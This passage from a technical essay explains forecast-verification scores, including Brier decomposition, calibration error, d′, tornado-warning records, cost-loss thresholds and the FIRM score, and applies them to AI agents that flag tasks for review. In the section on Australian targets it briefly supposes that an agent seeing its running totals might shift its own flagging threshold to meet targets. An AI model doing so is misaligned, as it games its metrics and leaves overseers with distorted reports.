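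For Tampere the sum is 0.0254 − 0.0602 + 0.1793 = 0.1445. Relabelling would have removed the reliability term, 0.0254, and raised the skill from 0.19 to 0.34. The forecasts for two days ahead have almost the same reliability term, 0.027, but their resolution is only 0.036, compared with 0.0602. The forecasters overstated the chance of rain by about as much when looking a day further ahead, but were worse at telling wet days from dry ones.

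### Three agents on the same 1,000 tasks

Imagine three agents that state probabilities for the 1,000 tasks of the running example, in which 30 of the 80 flagged tasks and 20 of the other 920 needed correction:

- Agent A says 5% every time.
- Agent B says 37.5% for the 80 flagged tasks and 2.2% for the rest, which are the frequencies actually observed in the two groups.
- Agent C sorts the tasks exactly as B does, but says 90% and 0%.

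| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0383 | 0.0608 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.19 | −0.28 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.29 | 0.22 | infinite |

C scores worse than A, even though A uses no information about individual tasks. Two-thirds of C's Brier score comes from the 50 false alarms, each with a squared error of 0.81 because C put the probability of error at 90%. Most of the rest comes from the 20 errors to which C gave a probability of zero. Those 20 also make C's logarithmic score infinite. If C's probabilities had a floor of 0.1%, its logarithmic score would be 0.37, still worse than A's.

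Yet C is the more useful agent. An engineer who replaces every 90% with 37.5% and every 0% with 2.2% turns C into B without changing the model. Relabeling can't improve A, because its only label is already correct. Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. A would need better information or better judgment to improve.

Mean absolute error would rank B and C in the wrong order. It is 0.068 for C and 0.077 for B, and an agent that always said 0% would score better than both, at 0.050.

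Stanski and colleagues defend forecasters who behave a little like C. In their experience, it is often worth giving up some reliability for sharper forecasts, because a bold number alerts the people who use it. That is a fair point about a busy forecast office, but it is weaker for agents, because software can send an alert whenever the probability passes a threshold, and 37.5% works as well for that as 90%. An inflated number would also mislead anyone who used it to decide how many reviewers to hire.

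Relabelling has a practical limit because the correct labels depend on the base rate. Suppose B moves to the workload with a base rate of 1% described earlier, where only about 10% of its flagged tasks need correction. If B keeps forecasting 37.5% and 2.2%, its skill falls from 0.19 to −0.41. B still sorts tasks as well as before, but the engineer has to refit the labels for the new workload.

Even with new labels, neither form of the Brier score allows a fair comparison across workloads. At base rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, a correctly relabelled B has Brier scores of 0.009, 0.038 and 0.104, so it appears to do best where errors are rare. Judged by its skill scores of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.35, it appears to do best where errors are common. Stanski and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that Brier scores usually lie between 0.10 and 0.25, and below 0.10 for rare events. All three agents look excellent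 by that standard, even though one has negative skill.

The skill score also depends on the reference forecast. Siegert argues that the overall base rate is often a poor reference, because a forecaster could easily beat it with simple information such as the season. Suppose half of an agent's tasks come from the 1% workload and half from the 20% workload. An agent that stated 1% or 20% according to the source would have a skill of about 0.10, even if it could not identify the bad tasks within either workload. A stricter reference would use a separate base rate for each kind of task, so that the agent gets credit only for improving on those rates.

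### Expected calibration error

Machine learning papers often summarize calibration, their word for reliability, with the expected calibration error. The scorer sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates:

expected calibration error = average over all cases of |mean stated probability in the bin − observed frequency in the bin|

Expected calibration error is similar to the square root of the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, but it averages absolute differences instead of squared ones. It has no counterpart to Murphy's resolution term.

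Agent A has an expected calibration error of 0, a perfect score, because it forecast 5% and 5% of its tasks needed correction. B also scores 0, so the measure does not distinguish an agent that finds 30 of the 50 errors from one that finds none. C scores 0.08 × 0.525 + 0.92 × 0.022 = 0.062.

The Tampere forecasts have an expected calibration error of 0.14, more than twice C's, although their skill is 0.19 and C's is −0.28. C benefits from the 920 tasks for which it forecasts 0%, because they make up 92% of the average and almost any low forecast is nearly right for them. When errors are rare, a low expected calibration error is therefore easy to achieve and proves little. This weakness becomes more serious once a model is trained against such a test.

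The measure is still useful for the narrow purpose of checking whether the labels need correcting. Anyone who reports it should also report the resolution or the Brier skill score.

### What bins and small samples can hide

The Tampere forecasters used only eleven probabilities, which made the groups obvious. An agent may say 3.1% for one task and 3.4% for the next, so the scorer has to choose bins. Wide bins can hide poor calibration. Suppose an agent divides B's 920 unflagged tasks into two halves, says 0% for one half and 4.3% for the other, and all 20 errors fall in the 0% half. The agent has swapped the correct probabilities for the two halves. But a bin from 0% to 10% contains both halves, with a mean stated probability of 2.2% and an observed frequency of 2.2%, so the expected calibration error for the bin is zero. Agents that rarely make errors will put most of their tasks in that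 lowest bin. Narrower bins near zero, or bins with equal numbers of tasks, would reveal more.

Binning can also stop Murphy's three terms from adding up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that this happens when the probabilities vary within a bin, and that two further terms make up the difference. In their test on 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than average, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19 when there were few bins. Reliability and resolution both generally rose with the number of bins, so two papers that use different bins can report different values of each for identical forecasts. The Brier score itself can be calculated without bins. Siegert's method of subtracting scores also keeps the sum exact, and it allows smoother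 ways of relabelling, such as logistic regression.

Very narrow bins contain too few cases. Stanski and colleagues suggest that a reliability curve is usually stable with more than 50 cases at each probability. Only two of the eleven Tampere groups have that many. In the table, rain was less common after 60% forecasts than after 50% forecasts, but those groups had only six and eight wet days, so the difference is probably due to chance.

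Chance alone also makes forecasts look unreliable. Because observed frequencies rarely match the true chances exactly, a perfectly reliable forecaster who issued the Tampere probabilities on 346 days would still expect a reliability term of about 0.005, a fifth of the 0.0254 found. Relabelling with the same data then corrects for luck as well as real bias, which is why *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition overstates what relabelling can achieve. It is safer to fit the new labels on one set of tasks and score them on another. This would make little difference for C, which has only two labels to fit, but without it an agent with 50 labels and 1,000 tasks could appear to gain a great deal from noise.

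Skill scores are most sensitive to small samples because the reference can change as much as the forecasts. At Saskatoon in Canada, the monthly skill of rain forecasts was 45% in January 1985 and −65% in February. The Brier scores moved much less, and Stanski and colleagues attribute the swing to the weather rather than the forecasters. They also give an invented example of 250 forecasts of heavy rain, with a long-term base rate of 2%. The forecaster says 60% five times, and heavy rain follows once. If heavy rain occurs five times in the whole sample, the skill is −13%. (The text prints −15%, apparently because of a division error.) If the only heavy rain in the sample is the one that followed a 60% forecast, the skill is −60%.

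The skill score also has a theoretical weakness. It is not strictly proper, because the reference score in its denominator can depend on the outcomes. Stanski and colleagues doubt that a forecaster could exploit this from day to day, because nobody knows the reference score until the sample is complete.

For the agents, 1,000 tasks are enough to distinguish B from A, but not by a wide margin. B's Brier score is lower by 0.0092, with a standard error of about 0.0030. With only 100 tasks, the standard error would be as large as the gap, and a company could easily conclude that the agent with no information was better. Asking the agent for a probability at every step would produce more numbers but not more separate cases, because all the steps of a task share its outcome.

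## United States tornado warnings, 1986 to 2016, and the choice of threshold

Tornado warnings in the United States carry no probability. A forecaster watching a storm on radar either issues a warning or does not, and the decision depends on how well the forecaster can read the storm and how much evidence they require before warning. After 2011, the National Weather Service gave advance warning of a much smaller share of tornadoes. Two researchers used signal detection theory to examine whether its forecasters had become worse at judging storms or had only begun to require more evidence. The same theory can separate how well an AI agent judges cases from how readily it flags them.

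### Thirty-one years of warnings

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, went through the service's archive of warnings and tornadoes from 1986 to 2016. They sorted the tornadoes by whether a warning came before touchdown, while the tornado was on the ground, or never:

| Year | Before touchdown | During the tornado | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
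| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2013 | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The first column is the hit rate if only advance warnings count. It rose by 44 percentage points over 25 years, then fell by 20 over the next five. For tornadoes with advance warning, the mean lead time was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no clear trend, and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016. So until 2011, forecasters gave advance warning of a growing share of tornadoes, but the warnings did not come earlier.

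Brooks and Correia (2016), in *Warnings (Tornado) Facts*, estimated that starting in 2012 the hit rate fell by about 0.15 and the false alarm ratio by 0.06, and noted that official warning procedures had not changed at the time. The service had become much worse by its hit rate but better by its false alarm ratio.

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and hearing in the 1950s, treats everything a forecaster knows about a storm as one number, which is higher when a tornado looks more likely. The forecaster warns whenever the number exceeds some threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold results in some missed tornadoes and some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. Reducing both at once requires evidence that separates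 the two groups better, for example from a better radar.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the numbers in each group follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation in both. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A forecaster whose evidence is useless has a d′ of 0. One table of hits and false alarms is enough to calculate it:

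d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false detection rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. The agent in the running example flags 5.3% of sound tasks, so its threshold is 1.62 standard deviations above their average. It flags 60% of the tasks that need correction, so the threshold is 0.25 standard deviations below their average. The two averages are therefore 1.87 standard deviations apart.

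The relative operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false detection rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the agent flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Useless evidence produces a straight diagonal between those corners, and better evidence bends the curve toward the top left. The area under the curve measures how well a model's confidence separates errors from correct answers. Yona and colleagues put this area between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. A d′ of 1.87 corresponds to an area of 0.91, so the invented agent judges rather well.

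The ROC curve depends only on how the evidence ranks the tasks, so Agents B and C from the previous section have the same curve despite their very different Brier scores. A company that uses the stated probabilities for planning also needs a reliability diagram.

### One agent with three thresholds

Suppose an engineer makes two copies of the running agent and changes only the threshold. The strict copy has a false detection rate of 0.01 and the loose copy 0.15. With d′ fixed at 1.87, the theory predicts the rest:

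| Per 1,000 tasks, 50 needing correction | Strict | Original | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detection rate | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| Hit rate | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hits | 16 | 30 | 40 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 | 143 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Percent correct | 95.7 | 93.0 | 84.7 |
| CSI | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Peirce | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

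(The scores come from unrounded counts.) All three agents judge equally well, but the strict copy has the highest percent correct, the original has the highest CSI, and the loose copy has the highest Peirce score. A company that chose among the agents by one of these scores would be choosing a threshold, perhaps without noticing.

We can also express the thresholds as probabilities. Evidence exactly at the original threshold is 3.6 times as common among tasks that need correction as among sound ones. Sound tasks outnumber the others 19 to 1, so a task at that threshold has a 3.6 / (3.6 + 19), or 16%, chance of needing correction. The strict copy flags tasks when this chance is above 42%, and the loose copy when it is above 6%. As the threshold falls, each extra error caught brings more false alarms, about three between strict and original and about nine between original and loose. How many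 false alarms are worth accepting depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless review, as the Australian weather warnings in the next section illustrate.

These predictions assume that the two distributions are normal, and a single table is not enough to test that assumption. Suppose 15 of the 50 errors are undetectable to the agent, so it flags them only as often as it flags sound tasks. The agent's table at the original threshold could be exactly the same, but the loose copy would then catch 70% of the errors instead of 80%, and the strict copy 43% instead of 33%. Anyone who plans to move an agent's threshold should first measure its hits and false alarms at several settings, or collect stated probabilities and trace the curve from those.

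### What changed in 2012

Placing tornado warnings on an ROC curve requires a count of correct negatives, the storms for which a forecaster rightly issued no warning, but nobody records these. Brooks and Correia therefore assume that tornadoes make up 10% of the cases that forecasters seriously consider.

Round numbers provide a check on their reading. In 2008–2011 the hit rate for advance warnings averaged 0.66, and the false alarm ratio was near 0.75. If tornadoes made up 10% of cases, the false detection rate was 0.22 and d′ was 1.18. In 2013–2016 the hit rate averaged 0.51. If the false alarm ratio was 0.06 lower, at 0.69, the false detection rate was 0.13 and d′ was 1.17. Forecasters distinguished tornadoes from harmless storms about as well as before, but required more evidence before issuing a warning. Per 100 tornadoes, about 15 more occurred without advance warning, and forecasters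 issued about 85 fewer false alarms. False alarms fell by more than 40%, but the false alarm ratio fell by less than a tenth of its value because hits fell too.

The earlier improvement had more than one source. Brooks and Correia find that d′ rose in the early 1990s, most likely because of new Doppler radars, and again in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s, the yearly points moved up along a single curve, which suggests that forecasters had lowered their threshold for issuing warnings.

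The likely reason for the reversal is the tornado that killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. Official reviews after that spring's tornadoes called for fewer false alarms. A few years earlier, NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, had explained missing its false alarm target for fiscal 2005 by citing surveys in which emergency managers and the media found more false alarms "tolerable" if they brought better detection and longer lead times.

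Other evidence fits a change of threshold. Tornadoes had hardly changed, and the different mix of weak and strong ones explains less than a tenth of the drop in the hit rate. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, show little or no change in 2012. The hit rate also fell most for weak tornadoes. A higher threshold would have this effect if weak tornadoes give fainter evidence, because forecasters would miss the borderline cases first.

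Besides changing the threshold, forecasters shortened the default warning from 45 minutes to about 30. A shorter warning can expire before the tornado arrives, which lowers the hit rate, cuts off the longest lead times, and turns some hits into false alarms. Shorter warnings alone should therefore have raised the false alarm ratio, but it fell.

The assumed 10% is the weakest part of the argument. Brooks and Correia call it arbitrary but say that other values would not change the picture qualitatively, and they consider 5% and 20% unlikely. With the figures above, d′ would fall from 1.67 to 1.58 at 5% and rise from 0.42 to 0.59 at 20%. The claim that skill stayed exactly constant therefore depends partly on the assumption, but the claim that the threshold moved is more secure. Even the fall in d′ at 5% would have lowered the hit rate by only about 0.03 at an unchanged false detection rate,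 a small part of the actual drop of 0.15.

Values of d′ are comparable only between tables that count cases in the same way. Finley's table from 1884 gives a d′ of 2.06, far above the 1 to 1.35 that Brooks and Correia estimate for 2008–2011, though Finley was surely no better than forecasters with Doppler radar. His 2,680 correct negatives include many occasions when nobody would have expected a tornado, while the modern estimate leaves out the easy cases. Counting every tool call as a case raises the agent's d′ from 1.87 to 3.06, though it raises the Peirce score only from 0.55 to 0.60.

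### Warnings that come after touchdown

Until October 2007 the National Weather Service counted a warning as a hit even if the tornado was already on the ground. Its *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives a detection rate of 79% for fiscal 2003. Brooks and Correia found that in calendar 2003, 72% of tornadoes had a warning before touchdown and another 7.5% had one only afterward. They point out that under the old definition, a service that never warned in advance but identified every tornado once it had formed would have a perfect hit rate of 1.

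Counting late warnings as hits also makes the decline in the hit rate after 2011 look smaller. Between 2011 and 2016 the rate fell by 20 percentage points if only advance warnings count, but by 14 if late ones count too, because late warnings became more common.

The official lead time caused a different confusion. Before October 2007 the service gave a lead time of zero to every tornado with a late warning or none, and then averaged over all tornadoes. That makes the official figure a product:

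official lead time = share of tornadoes with advance warning × mean lead time of those warnings

If the average lead time of advance warnings had stayed at 18.8 minutes, the official lead time would have risen from about 5 minutes in 1986 to about 13 in 2011, even though those warnings came no earlier.

Since October 2007 the service has scored each tornado minute by minute, so a late warning earns partial credit. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commerce Department's inspector general, gives the example of a tornado in northern Texas on December 13, 2022. It stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after touchdown. The first seven of its 17 one-minute segments count as zero. The remaining ten have lead times of 0 to 9 minutes, which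 add up to 45, so the average lead time is 45 / 17 = 2.65 minutes. The official lead time is therefore positive, even though people where the tornado touched down had no warning. People further along the path did get some notice, so partial credit is reasonable as long as readers know what the number means. NOAA's public dashboard, however, still described lead time as the interval between the warning and the tornado.

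Agents can flag late too. Suppose 12 of the example agent's 30 hits came only after it had paid the refund. The hit rate is 0.60 if those flags count and 18 / 50 = 0.36 if they don't. An employee may be able to reverse a refund within the hour, so a late flag can still help, but an email sent to the wrong customer can't be recalled. If the log records the times of each flag and action, the scorer can report the two hit rates separately. The scorer should then average lead time, the time between a flag and the action becoming irreversible, over the early flags only, without counting misses as zeros.

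Late flags are also based on better evidence. An agent that has already run a command can read the error message, much as a forecaster can wait until someone reports a tornado on the ground. If early and late flags go into the same table, d′ partly measures how well the agent recognizes damage, and an agent that always acts before flagging may appear to have better judgment.

### The record since 2016

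The Weather Service has stayed at the more cautious end of the curve. Its goals are to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, scored minute by minute, with a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. From fiscal 2011 through fiscal 2022, the last year Bewley and colleagues examined, it missed the detection and lead time goals every year but met the false alarm goal in nine of the 12 years. NOAA's public dataset *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* includes detection rates of 57%, 58% and 61% for years when the goal was 72%. Bewley and colleagues calculate that minute-by-minute scoring adds 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the lead time at touchdown, which implies an official lead time of about 8 minutes for the years since 2017.

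Bewley and colleagues mention the threshold explanation but could not determine what caused the decline. The people they interviewed acknowledged the decline. Results also differed between local offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and the evaluators could not tell why.

Warnings for the most dangerous tornadoes have done better than the national averages. The service has met its official lead time goal since 2008 for tornadoes rated 3 or higher on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs from 0 to 5 according to damage. These tornadoes make up only about 3% of the total, so they have little effect on the averages. Someone scoring an agent could likewise report serious errors separately, because a few wrong drug doses would barely change an average that included hundreds of misspelled names.

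The service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director (Graham, 2026). If the false alarm ratio is still about 0.7, no tornado followed about 2,100 of them. Forecasters could detect more tornadoes by lowering the threshold again, but false alarms would rise. To improve on both, they need better evidence, which the Warn-on-Forecast System is meant to provide. The Weather Service began using this forecasting model in a demonstration role in 2025. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the annual report of the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), describes how forecasters using the system's output alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado that March. The system's effect on d′ will depend on how often such early alerts are false alarms.

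## Australian weather warnings, the cost of errors and targets that can be gamed

The right threshold for a warning depends on how serious misses and false alarms are, but most scores imply a threshold that nobody chose. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2022), Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology worked out what forecasters would do if they tried to maximise such scores. They then proposed a score that starts from how serious each kind of error is.

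### Meeting a fire-weather target

The Bureau's yearly targets for fire-weather warnings are a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4 in each region. The US Weather Service sets the same kind of goals for tornado warnings. Setting targets for both ratios seems safer than setting one, because a forecaster can easily improve either ratio alone.

Taggart and colleagues find that a workable plan for a well-calibrated forecaster at the start of the year is to warn when the chance of dangerous fire weather exceeds about 30%. But the best plan changes as results come in. Suppose a region has had 20 dangerous days so far, and its forecasters warned of 18 of them and raised 14 false alarms. The hit rate is 0.90, well above the target, but the false alarm ratio is 0.44. Five more dangerous days will come before the year ends.

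If the forecasters carry on as before, they might catch all five days and raise four more false alarms. The region would then fail, with a hit rate of 0.92 and a false alarm ratio of 0.44. If they warn only when they are nearly certain, they might catch three days, miss two and raise no more false alarms. The region would then pass, with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm ratio of 0.40. These numbers are invented, but Taggart and colleagues describe this strategy and call such outcomes "highly undesirable".

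The targets also give a very accurate forecaster little reason to improve, because it can meet them with almost any threshold. And they are harder to meet where events are rare. Suppose an engineer lowers the running agent's threshold until its hit rate reaches 0.7. Under the normal-distribution model from the previous section, its false alarm ratio would be 0.71 on the workload with a base rate of 5%, and 0.34 on the workload with 20%. The agent would meet the targets only on the second workload, where it makes more mistakes.

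If a company sets quarterly targets like these for an agent, whoever controls the threshold has the same incentive. An agent that can see its running totals might adjust the threshold itself.

### The best strategy under each score

The running agent would need a different threshold for each score, even though its estimates stay the same:

| Score | Best strategy | Threshold for the running agent |
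|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Flag everything | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | Flag nothing | 100% |
| Percent correct | Flag if an error is more likely than not | 50% |
| CSI and F1 | Flag if the chance of error exceeds CSI / (1 + CSI) | 23% |
| Peirce | Flag if the chance of error exceeds the base rate | 5% |
| Extreme dependency score | Flag everything | 0% |

With a Peirce threshold of 5%, the model predicts that the agent would catch 41 of the 50 errors and raise 166 false alarms. On the workload with a base rate of 1%, the threshold would drop to 1%, and the agent would catch eight errors and raise about 173 false alarms. Taggart and colleagues warn that so many false alarms could erode public trust in a warning service. An employee reading the agent's flags would probably lose patience too.

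Statisticians designed the extreme dependency score for rare events, and the German Weather Service has used it for its short-range storm warnings. *Forecast verification* gives the formula:

extreme dependency score = 2 × ln(events / all cases) / ln(hits / all cases) − 1

The score leaves out false alarms, so an agent that flags all 1,000 tasks gets a perfect 1, while the agent in the running example gets 0.71. The score's inventors acknowledge that a warning threshold of zero maximizes it. They advise using it only after adjusting the forecasts so that the number of warnings equals the number of events.

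### F1 and its moving threshold

The F1 score, machine learning's rescaled CSI, is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the share of flags that were needed:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI)

F1 therefore rises whenever the CSI rises, and the same strategy is best for both. To find it, suppose the agent considers one more flag, on a task with probability p of needing correction. On average, the flag adds p hits and 1 − p false alarms. The CSI equals hits divided by the sum of events and false alarms, and the number of events is fixed. The extra flag therefore raises the CSI if p / (1 − p) is greater than the current CSI, or equivalently if:

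p > CSI / (1 + CSI) = F1 / 2

For the running agent, that is 0.30 / 1.30 = 0.23. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove more generally that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 50%.

The agent's actual threshold was about 16% in the model, so it could raise its CSI from 0.30 to about 0.32 by withdrawing its least certain flags. False alarms would fall from 50 to about 28, and hits from 30 to about 25. This may be an improvement for a shop that loses little on a wrong refund, but F1 would rise just as much in a hospital, where a miss could do far more harm.

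The threshold also depends on the agent's past results. On the three workloads described earlier, with base rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, the agent's CSI implies thresholds of 9%, 23% and 33%. An agent using these thresholds would flag a refund with a 20% chance of being wrong in the first workload but not in the other two, even though the refund and the reviewer's time cost the same in all three.

Maximizing F1 lowers the threshold for flagging when an agent has less information. Agent A, which gives every task a 5% chance of error, gets its best F1 by flagging all 1,000 tasks. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything maximizes F1 for any classifier that gives every case the same probability, whatever the base rate. They found the same effect in software that assigns subject labels to medical articles from a list of 26,853. If the software has lost the information it needs to recognize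 a rare label, maximizing the average F1 across labels makes it assign that label often.

Being poorly informed does not give an agent a separate reason to ask more often, because its probabilities already include its ignorance. If a 5% chance of error does not justify a review, the agent's poor record on other tasks does not justify one either.

HiL-Bench, the benchmark with planted gaps, uses a version called Ask-F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that are relevant with the share of blockers it uncovers. Trinh and colleagues chose it to prevent agents from gaming the benchmark by asking many questions. In their example, an agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five blockers scores 14.5%.

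Ask-F1 penalizes agents that ask indiscriminately, but how likely a question must be to be relevant before it raises the score depends on the agent's overall score. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 22% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57%. If each relevant question resolves one blocker, Codex would raise its score with any question that has more than an 11% chance of being relevant, while Claude would need a chance above 29%, even though a person needs the same time to answer a question from either model.

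### What an error costs

Meteorologists have long used a simple model, called the cost-loss model, to decide when to act on a forecast. In the agent's case, an escalation costs C, whether or not it turns out to be needed. An error that goes uncorrected causes a loss L, which is greater than C:

| | Needs correction | Does not need correction |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | C | C |
| Carry on | L | 0 |

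If the chance that a task needs correction is p, carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Escalating is cheaper if C is less than p × L, so the rule is:

escalate if p > C / L

The cost-loss ratio, C / L, is the cost of a review divided by the loss it could prevent. The agent should escalate when the chance of error is above this ratio. If a review costs $2 and a wrong refund costs $20, the threshold is 10%. If the same review could prevent a $2,000 loss, the threshold is 0.1%. The rule does not depend on the base rate, the agent's record or how much of the year is left.

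In the model, the reviewer corrects every escalated error and every escalation costs the same. If the reviewer catches only 80% of those errors, the threshold for refunds rises from 10% to 12.5%, because each escalation prevents less loss. A reviewer who receives hundreds of flags a day may also read the last ones carelessly, so a company may need to estimate C and L again after it changes the number of flags.

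The same reasoning can start from an existing threshold. Flagging at 16% is right if an error is about as bad as six escalations. The ratio of misses to false alarms is not a reliable way to set the threshold. For the agent in the running example, with 20 misses and 50 false alarms, this shortcut gives 20 / 70, or 29%. Taggart and colleagues tested it on simulated forecasts and found it badly biased, especially for rare events.

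### The value of the agent's flags

A company that knows C and L can calculate whether an agent's flags save money. Let one escalation cost 1 unit and one uncorrected error cost 10. Over the 1,000 tasks of the running example:

- never escalating costs 50 × 10 = 500;
- escalating everything costs 1,000;
- the agent's flags cost 80 and its 20 misses cost 200, a total of 280;
- perfect flags would cost 50.

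Relative economic value expresses the saving as a share of the saving that perfect flags would bring. The comparison is with the cheaper of the two policies that need no judgment, which here is never escalating:

relative economic value = (500 − 280) / (500 − 50) = 0.49

If an error costs only 4 times as much as an escalation, the same flags have a value of (200 − 160) / (200 − 50) = 0.27. If it costs twice as much, the value is (100 − 120) / (100 − 50) = −0.40, so the company would save money by ignoring the flags and letting every task through.

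The next table adds the strict and loose copies from the previous section, which judge as well as the original but flag at 42% and 6%:

| Cost of one error, in escalations | Best threshold | Strict copy | Original | Loose copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.14 | −0.40 | −2.05 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 2.5% | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

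No copy is best in every row. *Forecast verification* therefore recommends plotting value against the cost-loss ratio instead of reporting one number. If the agent states probabilities, each user can apply the threshold that suits their costs.

The original agent's flags are worth having if an error costs between about 2.7 and 46 times as much as an escalation. These limits correspond to cost-loss ratios of 37.5% and 2.2%, the shares of flagged and unflagged tasks that needed correction. No tasks are worth reviewing for a company with a ratio above 37.5%, and all of them are if the ratio is below 2.2%.

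In the row for 20 escalations, the three values equal the Peirce scores of the three copies because the cost-loss ratio in that row, 1/20, is also the base rate. Relative economic value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and its maximum equals the Peirce score.

### A score with a fixed threshold

Taggart and colleagues turn the cost-loss model into a score they call FIRM, short for Fixed Risk Multicategorical. It measures how much each mistake costs compared with perfect foresight. An unnecessary escalation wastes C. A miss costs L, but even someone with perfect foresight would have paid C to prevent it, so the avoidable part is L − C. Dividing both by L gives the penalties:

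penalty for a false alarm = C / L

penalty for a miss = 1 − C / L

Hits and correct negatives have no penalty, and lower scores are better. If an error is as bad as 10 escalations, the penalty is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss, so a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, not ten. The example agent's 50 false alarms and 20 misses give a score of 50 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 23. An agent that never flags would miss all 50 errors and score 50 × 0.9 = 45. The improvement is 1 − 23/45 = 0.49, which is again the relative economic value.

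Under FIRM, flagging a task has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × C / L, and not flagging it has an expected penalty of p × (1 − C / L). Flagging has the smaller expected penalty exactly when p is above C / L, so the best strategy is to flag the task in that case. The forecaster knows both penalties in advance and earlier results do not change them, so a fire-weather forecaster would have the same reasons to warn near the end of the year as at the beginning.

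When Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, they replaced Ask-F1 with a reward that works in much the same way. The model gains 0.3 for a question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also receives a reward equal to the share of blockers it uncovered. Tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new one, however well the model has done so far.

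Taggart and colleagues argue that the fixed threshold should often be higher for early warnings, because people lose confidence in warnings that forecasters later withdraw. In an example with rainfall forecasts, they count a withdrawn warning as 15 times worse than one issued only at the standard time. With a threshold of 25% for the next day, the best thresholds for two days ahead were 35% and 40% for the two forecasting systems they tested. Maximising the CSI instead leads to lower thresholds for earlier forecasts, because they tend to be less accurate. An agent that raises doubts while planning and drops them before acting could likewise need a higher threshold during planning.

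### Warnings in tiers: note, ask and stop

Many weather services issue several levels of warning. FIRM treats each boundary between levels as a separate yes/no forecast, gives it a weight and adds up the penalties. Taggart and colleagues' main example uses boundaries of 50 mm and 100 mm of rain in a day, with four times as much weight on the second. A miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, so forecasters should issue the highest level that has more than a 25% chance of being reached or exceeded.

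The study compared an automated system with the Bureau's official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. Calculated from the published counts, the penalties total 555 for the automated system and 567 for the official forecasts, and the difference was not statistically significant. Misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty, compared with only 49% for the official forecasts.

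The Peirce score gives a very different result for rain above 50 mm, with 0.65 for the official forecasts and 0.43 for the automated ones. Such rain occurred in fewer than 1% of cases, so the Peirce score hardly penalizes the official forecasts for raising more than twice as many false alarms. Splitting the FIRM penalties also shows how to improve both systems. The official forecasts overstated the chance of heavy rain, so they did best with a threshold of 34% instead of 25%, while the automated system understated it and did best at 16%.

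An agent can also have more responses than carrying on or handing over. It might leave a note for someone to read later, ask a question before the next step, or stop the task. These responses could match three levels of error: minor, serious and damaging. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, extend FIRM to cases where each level has its own threshold. They describe a fictional town where a river first floods a causeway, then closes a school and finally cuts off a third of the residents. With their weights and thresholds, the agent's penalties would be:

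| Response | Weight | Threshold | Penalty if not needed | Penalty if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Stop | 10 | 20% | 2.00 | 8.00 |

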